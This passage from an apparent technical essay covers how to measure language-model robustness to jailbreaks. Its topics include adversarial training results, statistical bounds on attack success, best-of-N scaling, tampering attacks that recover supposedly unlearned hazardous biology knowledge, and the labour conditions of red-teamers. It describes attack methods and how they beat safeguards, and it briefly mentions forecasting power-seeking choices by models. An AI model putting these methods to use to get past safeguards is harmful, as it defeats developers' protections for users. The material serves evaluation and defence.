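2. GPT-3 paraphrased the contractors' successful passages, and people checked that the new versions still contained injuries.
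3. Contractors rewrote violent passages with a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the score and suggested replacements that would lower it.

All four classifiers (the baseline and one from each round) were trained on the same number of passages, so the later ones had no advantage from extra data.

For the final comparison, contractors used the tool to attack all four classifiers over 14 days. Each day, the team randomly assigned each contractor one classifier without saying which it was, which gave the contractor a full day to learn its weaknesses. Other people checked that the successful passages described injuries. In a smaller experiment, contractors also attacked the first and last classifiers without the tool.

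| Measure (95% interval) | Baseline classifier | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per failure, with the tool | 13 (12–14) | 26 (24–29) |
| Minutes per failure, without the tool | 20 (16–24) | 44 (31–67) |
| Injuries missed in ordinary passages | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |

The ordinary passages came from a fresh sample of 100,033, of which 2,447 contained an injury. The classifiers missed so few of these because the team had set them very strictly. The classifiers also rejected about a quarter of the harmless passages.

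Finding a failure took twice as long after the training, but the number of misses on ordinary text hadn't changed. In September 2022, Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* said that the training hadn't reduced random failures or eliminated the egregious ones, and that the team's original announcement had been too positive. One of the researchers, using the tool, had taken about 40 minutes to find a failure in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The final classifier gave this sentence a 0.10% chance of containing an injury.

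The team suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to recognise the contractors' style. One likely reason, which emerges in Filan's podcast interview with the project's leader, *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, is that the contractors kept using the same few strategies. They also mostly submitted borderline injuries, because the team had asked them to push the score as low as possible, so the classifier had few egregious examples to learn from.

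Training on the first two rounds of attacks slowed down contractors who used the tool, even though that training included no tool-assisted passages. This is some evidence of a broader gain, but many of the same habits probably carried over from one round to the next.

The data also don't quite support the statement that random failures hadn't fallen. With 2 misses in 2,447, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.01% to 0.3%, so it could have halved without the test showing it. Detecting such a change would have required many times as many passages, and people had already labelled each of the 100,033 passages at least twice.

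The effort needed to break a model and its failure rate can change independently because they depend on different inputs. Suppose testers need ten minutes to get a spoiler from the film bot, and training against role-plays raises this to 20 (invented figures). Ordinary visitors who ask whether the dog survives still get an answer, because the bot doesn't treat this as a question about the ending, and training against role-plays won't fix that. A developer could also fix the dog question and greatly reduce accidental spoilers while attackers still needed only ten minutes. A developer who wants to know whether a model has improved therefore has to measure both effort and failure rate.

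### What a test with no failures can rule out

Redwood's classifiers failed at least twice. A developer will often see no failures at all, which doesn't mean that the failure rate is zero.

Suppose 300 independent attacks on the film bot all fail. If the true success rate were 1%, this would happen with probability 0.99^300, or about 5%, and a higher rate would make it even less likely. Statisticians therefore call 1% the 95% upper bound on the success rate. For *n* attacks without a success, the bound is roughly 3/*n*, so it takes about 30,000 attacks, all failing, to show that the rate is below one in 10,000, and about three million to show that it's below one in a million.

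VentureBeat reported that 200 attempts to break Claude Opus 4.6 in restricted coding all failed. If the attempts were independent, the 95% upper bound on the success rate per attempt is about 1.5%. At that rate, an attacker who made another 200 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, so a model that blocks all 200 attempts could still have a serious weakness.

The calculation assumes that the grader detects every successful attack and that the test attacks are a random sample of those the model will face. Attackers violate the second assumption by tailoring their attacks to the model they want to break.

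Developers can't get a valid bound by patching the bot and then repeating the same 300 attacks, because those attacks are now known. They need 300 new ones.

### From one attempt to a thousand

Attackers can also try again. By the formula for independent attempts, a 1% chance of success per attempt becomes 63% over 100.

The formula can fail badly when goals differ in difficulty, as the results for Opus 4.6 on a graphical desktop showed. Suppose half the attacker's goals have a 2% chance of success per attempt and the other half are impossible. The average is still 1%, but with 100 attempts at each goal the attacker will achieve only 43% of them, and more attempts can never raise that above half.

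The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, in a Gray Swan benchmark, attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had independently had a 4.7% chance, the rates would have been 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100. The independence estimate is close for ten attempts, when attacks are still succeeding on the easy goals, but much too high for 100, when mostly hard goals remain.

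*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains the pattern. The chance that any single goal remains unachieved falls exponentially with the number of attempts. But if enough goals have a tiny chance of success per attempt, the average across all goals falls much more slowly, following a power law. Each tenfold increase in attempts then reduces the share of unachieved goals by roughly the same factor.

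This makes it possible to predict the results of a large attack from a small one. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, made 100 attempts at each of 159 harmful requests and predicted how many requests 1,000 attempts would break. Their formula is:

share unbroken after *N* attempts = share unbroken after *n* attempts × (*n*/*N*)^*α*

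The number *α* describes how an attack's chance of success varies between requests, and it was estimated from the number of successes on each request. The smaller *α* is, the more slowly attacks succeed on the remaining requests. Across 12 combinations of attack, model and grader, the predictions were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points.

A simpler method, which estimated a separate success rate for each request and put it into the formula for independent attempts, had an average error of 12.04 points. It assigns a rate of zero to any request with no successes in 100 attempts, but if the true rate is 0.5%, an attack will almost certainly succeed within 1,000 attempts. For example, an attack that randomly altered letters succeeded on 92.6% of the requests on GPT-4.1-mini, while the simpler method predicted 77.2% and the team's formula predicted 89.4%. Noisy estimates for each request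 therefore understate the danger of a long attack, while a single average for all requests exaggerates it.

We can roughly apply the same reasoning to Opus 4.5. The unbroken share fell from 66.4% after ten attempts to 37% after 100, so the tenfold increase in attempts multiplied it by 0.56. If the next tenfold increase had the same effect, about 21% would remain unbroken after 1,000 attempts.

Feng and colleagues also found that the ranking of two attacks can reverse as the number of attempts grows. The letter-altering attack did worse than another attack with one attempt per request, but better with 15. The ranking of two versions of a model could presumably reverse in the same way, so a patch that looks good after one attempt may not look good after 100.

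All these calculations assume that the attacker doesn't learn from earlier attempts. Someone who revises an attack after each failure may be more likely to succeed on the fiftieth attempt than on the first, and would then do better than the formula predicts. Measuring how long experts need to find a jailbreak accounts for this learning, but is much more expensive to repeat.

### A thousand prompts from twenty families

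Test attacks often resemble each other, so a large test is less informative than it looks. Suppose a developer tests the film bot on 1,000 prompts, 50 from each of 20 attack families. If one usher role-play fails, the other 49 probably will too, so they add little information.

Statisticians describe this resemblance with a correlation, *ρ*. At 0, the result for one prompt reveals nothing about the others in its family. At 1, they all succeed or all fail together. With *m* prompts in each family, the number of independent prompts that would carry the same information is:

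effective number = total prompts ÷ [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]

If *ρ* is 0.3 (again an invented value), the 1,000 prompts carry about as much information as 1,000 ÷ 15.7, or 64, independent ones. If none of the 1,000 succeeds, the upper bound on the success rate is about 4.6% instead of 0.3%.

Having few independent prompts also makes comparisons between versions less precise. Suppose a patch reduces the ASR per attempt from 40% to 32%, and each version is tested on a separate sample of prompts. With 1,000 independent prompts per version, the 95% interval for the improvement runs from about 4 to 12 percentage points. With 64, it runs from about a 9-point deterioration to a 25-point improvement. Testing both versions on the same unseen prompts would usually narrow the interval, because differences between prompts would partly cancel out.

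Writing more prompts from the same 20 families hardly helps. Even 100,000 of them would give only as much information as 67 independent prompts, whereas 1,000 prompts spread over 200 families would give as much as about 455.

The four attack families in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* produced hundreds of thousands of attempts, which is enough to measure how well those four work. But with the invented correlation of 0.3, four families can't provide more evidence about attacks in general than about 13 independent attempts would, however many attempts they produce.

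The formula assumes that all families are the same size and have the same correlation. More importantly, it assumes that the tested families are a random sample of those that attackers will use. Even then, correcting for clustering gives a margin of error only for the average family, not for the most effective one.

### Failures that neither team found

Testers can also estimate how many types of failure they have missed. In an invented example, two teams attack the film bot separately. The first finds 40 types of failure and the second finds 30, including 12 that the first also found. The second team therefore found 12 of the first team's 40, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all types, there are 30 ÷ 0.3, or 100, in total. The teams have found 58 between them, so about 42 remain to be found.

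This is capture-recapture, which ecologists use to estimate the size of an animal population by marking some animals, releasing them and seeing how many turn up in a later catch. Chapman's formula, which corrects for small samples, gives 97 instead of 100. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) recounts how software engineers have used the method to estimate how many defects an inspection missed, treating each inspector's list as a catch. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) cites a more recent use, in which a system called VSAT estimates how complete a language model's security audit of a web application is.

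The method assumes that the bot does not change between the two searches, which rules out patching it after the first. It also assumes that the teams agree on when two failures belong to the same type, that they search independently, and that each type is equally easy to find. Red-teaming is likely to violate the last two assumptions.

If both teams have read the same published jailbreaks, they'll find many of the same failures, and the estimate will be too low. The same happens when some failures are harder to find than others. Suppose the bot has 200 types of failure, 40 of them easy to find and 160 hard. The first team finds 60% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, which makes 40. The second finds 45% of the easy ones and 7.5% of the hard ones, which makes 30. On average, they'll have 12 in common, as before, so the formula still gives 100 instead of 200.

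The estimate can also be too high. If one team tries role-plays and the other tries codes, their lists will barely overlap even if they have found nearly everything. The study of the Lean formalization describes an earlier count with this problem, which combined a list of citations by label with a list of citations by name. Authors usually need only one or the other, so few citations appeared on both lists, which inflated the estimated total. Testers who use capture-recapture should therefore keep the teams apart but give them the same instructions. Even then, it is safer to treat the estimate as a minimum, because some failures are almost certainly harder to find than others.

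*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) reviews two other methods that need only one team. Good–Turing estimation gives the chance that the next successful attack will belong to a family nobody has seen. If testers sort 200 successful attacks into families and ten families appear only once, the estimated chance is 10 ÷ 200, or 5%. Chao's lower bound estimates the minimum number of unseen families by squaring the number that appear once and dividing by twice the number that appear twice. If five families appear twice, the estimate is 10² ÷ (2 × 5), or at least ten unseen families.

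These methods predict what the same testers would find if they kept testing in the same way, so the predictions don't extend to a person with a new idea or an automated attacker rewarded for novelty.

### Forecasting rare failures from a smaller sample

A model that passes a test of 1,000 prompts may still fail once it receives millions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict such failures. A prompt that seems unable to break a model usually has a small chance of doing so. They measured this chance for every prompt in a test to see how close the model had come to failing.

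One method forecasts how the most dangerous prompt's chance of success rises as more prompts are sampled. If that chance is written as 10^−*x*, then in its forecasts *x* shrinks by the same proportion each time the number of prompts increases tenfold. The method estimates that proportion by converting each prompt's chance *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), and fitting a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test.

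Here is the calculation for the film bot before and after an imaginary patch:

| Number of prompts | Highest chance of a spoiler, old bot | Highest chance of a spoiler, patched bot |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 4.6% | 3.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 13% | 18% |

For the old bot, *x* falls from 3 to 2, shrinking by a third each time. For the patched bot, it falls from 6 to 3, halving each time. The patched bot looks ten times safer in a test of 1,000 prompts, but the worst of 100,000 prompts is more likely to work on it than on the old bot. The numbers are invented, and real patches may not behave like this, but the example shows why an improvement in a small test might not hold in a larger one.

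To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 of the prompts to forecast how likely the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts was to produce a harmful answer. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both from before safety training. Sampling enough answers would have taken a lot of compute, so the team mostly calculated the probability that the model would give one particular harmful answer.

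The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 prompts to 90,000. A factor of ten is small compared with the range of the chances themselves, which spanned many orders of magnitude. The average error was about a factor of 50, so a minority of the forecasts must have been very far off. A simpler method, which assumed that the scores followed a bell curve, was off by a factor of about 250 on average. It also underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the team's method.

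In a more realistic test, the team sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key piece of information. It predicted whether the best prompt would work more than half the time, and was right in 75% of cases. The method also worked for failures that involve no attacker. For example, the team forecast how likely a model would be to choose a power-seeking action in a multiple-choice question when given the worst of thousands of harmless-looking system prompts.

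The forecasts assume that later prompts come from the same source as the test prompts. A developer who tests 1,000 role-plays may learn how dangerous the worst of 100,000 role-plays will be, but nothing about requests in code. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers adapt and that they didn't study this. Each forecast also rests on only ten prompts, so an unlucky sample can make it inaccurate. They never checked forecasts for more than 1,000 times as many prompts as they tested, although leading models receive billions of prompts a day.

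### Attacking the model's internals

Another approach is to give the attacker more power than any user has, much as engineers test a bridge with a heavier load than it should ever carry. Evaluators then don't have to guess which prompts people will write. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) let attackers change the model itself. Some attacks altered its internal activity while it ran, and others altered its weights, for instance by fine-tuning. If a model withholds dangerous knowledge even under these attacks, a clever prompt is unlikely to extract it.

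In one study, researchers applied eight methods of "unlearning", which is training meant to remove particular knowledge, to Llama 3 8B, targeting its knowledge of hazardous biology. They saved each of the eight resulting models at eight stages and added one model from other researchers, for a total of 65. They attacked every model with five kinds of adversarial prompt and six kinds of tampering, then measured how many multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology it answered correctly.

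The unlearning method with the best overall score, representation rerouting, cut the share of correct answers from 70% to 26%, about the same as guessing. The best prompt attack raised it only to 28%, so a tester using only prompts would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. The best tampering attack raised it to 66%. None of the fine-tuning attacks used more than 16 training steps or 128 examples, which is very little for relearning a subject, so the unlearning had mostly hidden the knowledge.

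On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best of the five prompt attacks. AISI then ran its own attack, which the rest of the team hadn't seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65. The results were similar for nine versions of Llama 3 8B that were tested on refusing harmful requests instead of on unlearning.

Tampering therefore usually gave a conservative estimate of what an unseen prompt could do, but the five exceptions show that it isn't a guaranteed upper limit. The "64 of 65" figure also overstates the evidence, because nearly all the models were successive stages of the same eight training runs, and all came from one original model. They are clustered, much like prompts from one attack family. A different base model might behave differently.

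Tampering attacks can also help predict how vulnerable a model is to prompt attacks. Che and colleagues tried to predict the success of the worst prompt attack on each model from the results of four other attacks. Their predictions correlated with the actual results at 0.77 when all four were prompt attacks and at 0.83 when some were tampering attacks. Three patterns explained 89% of the variation in the success of all 11 attacks, which suggests that different attacks often exploit related weaknesses. This gives the optimists some support, since repairing a shared weakness should protect against more than one kind of attack.

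The main drawback of a conservative estimate is that it can overstate the risk too much to be useful. For representation rerouting, the gap between 28% and 66% might mean that better prompts exist, or that no prompt can do what fine-tuning does. People who use a model through a company's website can't change its weights, so 66% may greatly exaggerate the risk from them, but it is the relevant figure for a model that anyone can download. Only one unlearning method, TAR, resisted tampering well, and its models could barely write fluent text.

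A developer could learn more from the method by recording how much tampering each version withstands. If the old version's safeguards fail after two training steps and the patched version's fail after 200 (invented numbers), the patch has changed more than the model's response to familiar prompts. The comparison would need several runs per version, since Qi and colleagues found that just reordering the training examples can change the outcome. *TamperBench* (2026) provides a standard set of tampering attacks for such tests and measures how harmful and how capable the model is afterwards.

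## How hired red-teamers and annotators work, and why it matters for the results

Redwood's testers took 26 minutes to find a failure instead of 13, but that time depended on the testers as well as the classifier. Tired, inexperienced or hurried testers find fewer failures, which makes a model look more robust than it is. Annotators also affect the results, because developers train models and filters on their labels.

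Red-teamers and annotators include outsourced labellers, contractors on online platforms, specialists in fields such as law and biology, people competing for prizes, and developers' own staff. Journalists have mostly written about the labellers and contractors, few of whom attack models for a living. What we know about red-teamers comes from a few small studies.

### Labelling harmful text in Kenya

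In November 2021, OpenAI began sending text to Sama, an outsourcing company with an office in Nairobi. Much of the text described sexual abuse or violence in detail. About three dozen workers labelled the passages by type of harm, according to Perrigo's investigation for TIME, *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (2023). OpenAI trained a detector on the labels and built it into ChatGPT as a filter.

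The workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 for each hour of work. Three employees said Sama expected them to label between 150 and 250 passages in a nine-hour shift. All four employees Perrigo interviewed said the work had scarred them mentally and that counselling sessions were rare and unhelpful.

Sama gave different figures. It said the target was 70 passages per shift, that workers could earn up to $3.74 an hour after tax, and that they could see licensed therapists at any time, alone or in groups. The $12.50 also had to cover benefits, managers and premises. OpenAI said it set no productivity targets and understood that workers could opt out of any task without penalty.

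The dispute about targets also matters for label quality, because a worker has almost eight minutes per passage at 70 passages per shift but about two minutes at 250. Some passages ran to well over 1,000 words. Hard cases took longer. One worker asked OpenAI whether a story with ambiguous consent counted as sexual violence, and the documents Perrigo saw contain no reply.

Sama cancelled the work in February 2022, eight months early. Most of the team moved to lower-paid projects, and the rest lost their jobs. Such a workforce can disappear suddenly. In April 2026, Sama gave redundancy notices to 1,108 people after losing a single client, according to allAfrica's *Sama to Cut Over 1,100 Jobs in Nairobi After Meta Contract Ends*. That November, Perrigo (2026) reported in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* that the company was winding down.

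### Contractors in the United States and elsewhere

Low pay and tight time limits also occur in richer countries. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a study by the Communications Workers of America and TechEquity, draws on a survey of 160 data workers in the United States and 15 interviews. The median worker earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. Two thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% received any pay for waiting.

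Some employers set an estimated time for each task, and more than half of the workers with such estimates felt they were often too short to do the task accurately. Of all respondents, 87% said they regularly received tasks they hadn't been adequately trained for. These are the workers' own judgments, collected by organisations that campaign on their behalf, and the survey didn't compare the accuracy of rushed and unhurried work. Still, the workers' reports give some reason to doubt the accuracy of labels produced under these time limits.

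Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), an AFP report, shows how widely pay varies. A Venezuelan woman working from Colombia for five platforms earned 5 to 25 cents per task. Scale AI's Outlier advertised $30 to $50 an hour for people who knew biology or Malay, or who could discuss computer code in Spanish.

The same report covers lawsuits by people who did work close to red-teaming. They say Scale AI required them to talk to a chatbot about subjects such as suicide and poisoning without adequate protection. The company declined to comment on the cases, but told AFP that it warns workers about sensitive topics, lets them abandon any task, offers mental-health resources and an anonymous hotline, and pays at least the local minimum wage.

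### Specialists on short contracts

As models improved, developers began to need people who could judge answers about law or medicine. Reports from late 2026 give advertised rates of $100 an hour or more (Malone, *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs*, 2026) and up to $400 for lawyers (PYMNTS, *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models*, 2026). Mercor, one of the largest recruiters, screens applicants with AI-run video interviews. Its contractors call the pay excellent (Advisor Perspectives, *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?*, 2026).

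High pay rates don't guarantee steady work. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes even the best-paid specialists as expendable. The journalist Josh Dzieza found the same when he interviewed more than 30 data workers for The Verge and New York Magazine. 凤凰网 published a Chinese version of his article as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026).

One of the workers, Katya, started on a Mercor project in which she wrote questions, ideal answers and marking criteria. It ended within days. A later project was almost identical, but she also had to write questions that the model would fail, in the same amount of time and for $8 an hour less. Nearly everyone Dzieza interviewed described this pattern of rising demands, shorter time limits and falling pay. Managers removed people who couldn't keep up and replaced them with new recruits.

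Software called Insightful monitored the contractors' computers and recorded their hours to the second. Another contractor, Chris, was so afraid of dismissal that he switched it off while reading instructions, working unpaid to appear faster. If red-teamers did the same, their recorded hours would be too low, and a measure such as minutes per failure would make the model look easier to break than it is. Few other working conditions would have this effect.

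### Contractors who use AI

A retail specialist on one project had to write tasks that a model would fail. The time limit fell from eight hours per task to five, and then to three and a half. She switched off the monitoring software, gave her draft to Copilot and ChatGPT, and asked them how to change it so they couldn't answer it. Then she asked another chatbot whether the result sounded as if AI had written it.

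Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports for 404 Media that contractors commonly use language models to do their work on OpenAI's projects, some of which involve more than ten thousand people. Two contractors told Cox that people had lost their jobs for it. One contractor shared what appeared to be their own termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, which employed two of Cox's sources, said that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it catches.

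Contractors who use chatbots to do their work are hard to catch. An internal document forbids reviewers to use AI-detection software because it is unreliable. Reviewers look for signs such as repeated words, AI-style punctuation and very quick completion, and they mustn't tell contractors what gave them away. Contractors who disguise their use of AI well will stay on the project, so the number of dismissals doesn't show how much of the remaining data came from a chatbot.

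Developers pay for human data partly because people try things that models don't. If contractors secretly use a chatbot to write test attacks, the developer mistakes the work of another model, or possibly the one being tested, for human attacks. These attacks may closely resemble the automated attacks in the training data. The model would then resist many of them, and the developer would report a high generalisation ratio on "human" attacks that the model had, in effect, already seen in training.

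A change in the share of chatbot-written attacks can also create an apparent improvement. Suppose human-written attacks succeed against the film bot 20% of the time and chatbot-written attacks 5% (invented figures). If the chatbot's share rises from 10% to 50% between two tests, the ASR per attempt falls from 18.5% to 12.5%, although the bot hasn't changed.

The same problem affects grading. Developers often ask people to check an automated grader's verdicts. If those people consult a chatbot, the developer is comparing one model with another, and the two may make the same mistakes.

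Annotators' use of chatbots is well documented, but nobody has yet published a measurement of how much chatbot-written data has distorted a robustness test. Cox's sources mostly rated ordinary ChatGPT answers, and the retail specialist was writing difficult business tasks, not jailbreaks.

AI-written attacks are useful when the developer knows about them. One red-teamer in China used ChatGPT to turn a few pieces of convincing misinformation into many variants for testing a model, and the whole team adopted the method. A developer who knows about such attacks can count them as automated.

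Contractors can also spoil data without using AI. A fourth source, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox they sometimes chose between answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one. They doubted this made much difference, because hundreds of others were also rating answers.

### Who attacks the models

For *Organization Matters*, one of the few studies of red-teaming as a job, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed the Chinese red-teamer and 16 other people. The participants included company testers, outsourced testers, engineers and university researchers, all in China. Their average age was 26, only two were women, and more than half had less than a year's red-teaming experience. Ren and colleagues found them through social networks and personal referrals, so the figures don't represent the whole profession, even in China.

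Their accounts suggest that companies often give the work to junior people. One team consisted of four part-time interns. On another project, six junior red-teamers faced 17 senior engineers defending the system. Students also help build the attack collections that others reuse. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), which is based on interviews with 22 practitioners, includes several such students among its participants.

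Managers sometimes interfered with the tests. On the fifth day of one exercise, a boss hinted that the red team should let the defenders win, to avoid trouble later. In another, testers found a serious weakness in a weather-prediction system, and the company's leaders ordered them to stop. In most of the companies, red-teaming began only after developers had built the product, when fixing a basic flaw would be expensive. When managers cut a test short, it will record fewer failures even if nobody has fixed anything.

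Staff testers' inside knowledge may also narrow what they try. One participant said that red-teamers who understand how their colleagues trained a model tend to look for the bugs that the training suggests, which makes them less creative. Another said his manager had told the team to ignore attacks documented online because the engineers would already have fixed them. If nobody retries those attacks, a fix could stop working without the team noticing.

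Public contests attract a different group of people. Anthropic found most of the 405 people it invited to its first bounty through an announcement on its website. According to Sharma and colleagues, Claude 3 Opus, an earlier Anthropic model, scored the applicants' written answers from 1 to 5 for effort, skill and ethics, and the company admitted those with the highest scores. This probably produced a more capable group than open entry would have. But some of the most dangerous attackers would presumably score badly on ethics, and a language model may not be a good judge of unconventional talent.

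Contest pay is uncertain. Anthropic paid $95,000 for more than 3,000 hours of work, or less than $32 an hour on average. The prize fund for Gray Swan's late-2025 competition comes to about $86 for each of the 464 participants. A specialist who can earn $100 an hour has little financial reason to spend a week on such a contest, although many people enter for the challenge or the reputation.

### The strain of red-teaming

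A red-teamer often has to think like someone who would misuse the model. For *AURA*, Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024) surveyed 67 people who moderate content, label data or attack models, and interviewed 22. One tester read white-supremacist blogs to learn how the bloggers write. Some participants described guilt and intrusive thoughts, and those who got a model to produce harmful output could feel worse about themselves for it.

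Workers in the survey who spent more hours a week with harmful material tended to sleep worse (a correlation of 0.36), as did those who worked more hours without a break (0.43). These correlations don't show that the material caused the poor sleep. Nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare on average. Only nine people did any red-teaming, and their median exposure was 15 hours a week, much less than most of the others had. More than three quarters of the sample were full-time employees, and everyone had access to professional support, so the results may understate the strain on contractors.

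Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, argue that prompting a model to produce harmful output carries risks beyond those of reading it. They cite a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants gave electric shocks to a simulated learner and showed signs of stress even though they knew the learner wasn't real. The effect was weaker, but still measurable, when they communicated with the learner only by text. The argument is plausible, though giving shocks to a simulated person is quite different from asking a chatbot for a racist joke. Pendse and colleagues also note that red-teamers in an early Anthropic study felt positive about their tasks.

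Much of the remaining evidence comes from content moderators. *I've Seen Enough* (2025) assessed moderators through clinical interviews and suggests that red-teamers could face similar risks if their work is repetitive and poorly supported. But it didn't assess the moderators before they started the job, so some of their difficulties may have begun earlier. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) found little research on red-teamers themselves, and *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) still called such research limited.

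Strain could affect the results in several ways. One of Zhang's participants said that becoming hardened to harmful content can cloud a worker's judgment, which would be a problem for anyone grading attacks. Another found a prepared list of prompts reassuring because "I didn't come up with this". A manager might therefore use a list to protect testers, but this would replace an adaptive attack with a static one. Testers may also spend less time on the topics they find most upsetting, so the developer would record fewer failures there.

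Ren and colleagues describe a company where men who disliked testing for AI-generated pornography moved to other work or resigned, and managers gradually gave the task to women, whom they considered less likely to quit. Comparisons over time may therefore be least reliable for the most disturbing material, because its testers change most often.

### How pay and deadlines shape the attacks

Suppose the film bot's developer pays testers $5 for each spoiler. A tester who has found the usher role-play can write a new version every two minutes and earn $150 an hour. Finding a new attack family takes an hour and pays $5. Of 300 spoilers that the testers submit, 280 might be ushers. A patch that stops only ushers will then eliminate 93% of the known attacks, and the developer can report a huge improvement. (All of these numbers are invented.)

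Payment for success seems to influence what people write, as with the question-writers who earned a bonus for fooling BERT. Redwood's contractors and a leading contestant in Gray Swan's competition also reused ideas that had worked. None of these cases separates the effect of payment from the effect of having found something that works, so paying per success plausibly causes near-duplicates, but this is unproven. Paying by the hour, with a bonus for each new family of attacks, would remove the incentive to submit them.

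Deadlines also affect the result. Suppose a tester needs four hours on average to find a jailbreak and is equally likely to find one at any moment. The tester has an 86% chance of finding one within eight hours, but only a 58% chance within three and a half. If a developer tested an old model under the longer limit and a new one under the shorter, the new one would look much more robust even if the two were identical. The four-hour average is invented, but the retail specialist had these two limits at the start and end of her project.

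Short deadlines probably also change which attacks people find. A tester with little time will start with tricks that worked before and may never reach an attack that takes days to develop. Direct evidence shows that contractors feel rushed and that at least one turned to chatbots as a result, but it doesn't show that rushed red-teamers find easier attacks.

### Changes in the team between versions

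The invented example of chatbot-written attacks also applies to turnover. If experienced testers succeed 20% of the time and new ones 5%, replacing experienced testers with beginners will lower the success rate even though the model hasn't changed. If a team instead stays together and improves, its growing skill can hide a real gain in robustness.

Turnover is well documented. More than half of Ren's participants had been red-teaming for less than a year, and Mercor's projects replace people within weeks. Skill clearly matters too, since a few people accounted for a disproportionate share of the successes in the contests. Nobody seems to have measured how much of a published robustness gain came from a change of testers. Redwood avoided the problem because the same contractors attacked all its classifiers.

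### Languages and harms that nobody tests

If nobody on a red team speaks Swahili, the team will report no failures in Swahili. A reader of the results can't tell whether the model is robust in Swahili or wasn't tested in it. The same goes for harms that testers don't recognise or aren't asked to look for.

Some of the teams that Ren and colleagues studied worked from fixed lists. One tester received between 4,000 and 5,000 sensitive terms, compiled by government agencies and monitoring firms, and wrote prompts to see whether a chatbot would repeat any of them. Another said his team discussed only the keywords each member had to monitor and had no broader goal. Such a test misses harmful answers that contain none of the listed words. When the researchers asked participants whom they were protecting, the answers ranged from teenagers to the customers of an online shop.

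A more varied team would probably notice more, but hiring one person from each affected group wouldn't be enough. A tester in Zhang's study wanted a mix of backgrounds and warned that repeatedly seeing insults about one's own group can do lasting harm. Neither study measured which failures a narrow team misses. To find out, a developer could give two teams with different languages and backgrounds the same model and the same number of hours, then compare the types of failure they find.

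### Secrecy about the work

Many contractors don't know which company they work for. Mercor's projects have code names, and managers refer only to "the client". According to Dzieza, contractors who work out who the client is aren't allowed to tell even their colleagues. One agreement allows contractors to say only that they provide expertise in some field to help a leading AI lab improve its models.

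As with GPT-3, outsiders can't check what a developer has trained on. A tester bound by a confidentiality contract can't reveal that an attack in a published test is one they sold to the developer a year earlier. Testers can also cause leaks without realising it, if they write attacks for a training project and later reuse them in a test for the same unnamed client. The developer would then already have attacks that the test treats as unseen. There are no published examples of this, but such contracts would make one hard to discover.

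Developers have good reasons to keep the attacks secret, but those reasons don't apply to basic facts about the testers, such as how many there were, how long they worked and how they were paid.

### What developers should disclose

Existing documents aren't designed for this. Qian, Shaw and colleagues, in *Locating Risk*, point out that frameworks such as model cards, which are standard summaries of a model, pay little attention to the risks for the people who do the work. To interpret a claim about improved robustness, a reader needs the following information for both versions of the model:

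| What to disclose | What it helps a reader judge |
|---|---|
| How many testers there were, and how the developer recruited and screened them | How skilled the attackers were |
| How many testers attacked both versions, and who assigned them | Whether the team changed instead of the model |
| Languages, fields of expertise and harms covered | Which areas are untested |
| Hours worked, attempts made and time limits | Whether both versions faced the same effort |
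| How payment worked, and how many distinct attack families it produced | Whether near-duplicates inflated the count |
| Whether testers could use AI, and how the developer checked | Whether "human" attacks came from people |
| What testers knew about the model and its defences | Whether they could adapt their attacks |
| Whether any of them had also supplied attacks for training | Whether the test attacks were really unseen |
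| Whether managers restricted or stopped any tests | Whether failures went unrecorded |
| What warnings, breaks and support testers had, and which topics they could refuse | Which harms may have received less attention |

Warnings about harmful content could affect who takes part. For *Worker Discretion Advised*, Qian, Yang and colleagues held design sessions with 29 workers, platform representatives and task writers to find better ways of giving crowd workers these warnings. Workers should have them, but some will decline the task after reading them. If a developer introduces warnings between two tests, it should report how many people declined in each test.

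Developers could provide most of this without revealing any attacks. Anthropic's account of its first bounty already includes the number of people invited, the number who took part, an estimate of their hours, the payments and the screening method. To compare a later model with the prototype, readers would also need to know how many people tested both.

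## How labelling errors and extra refusals distort measured gains

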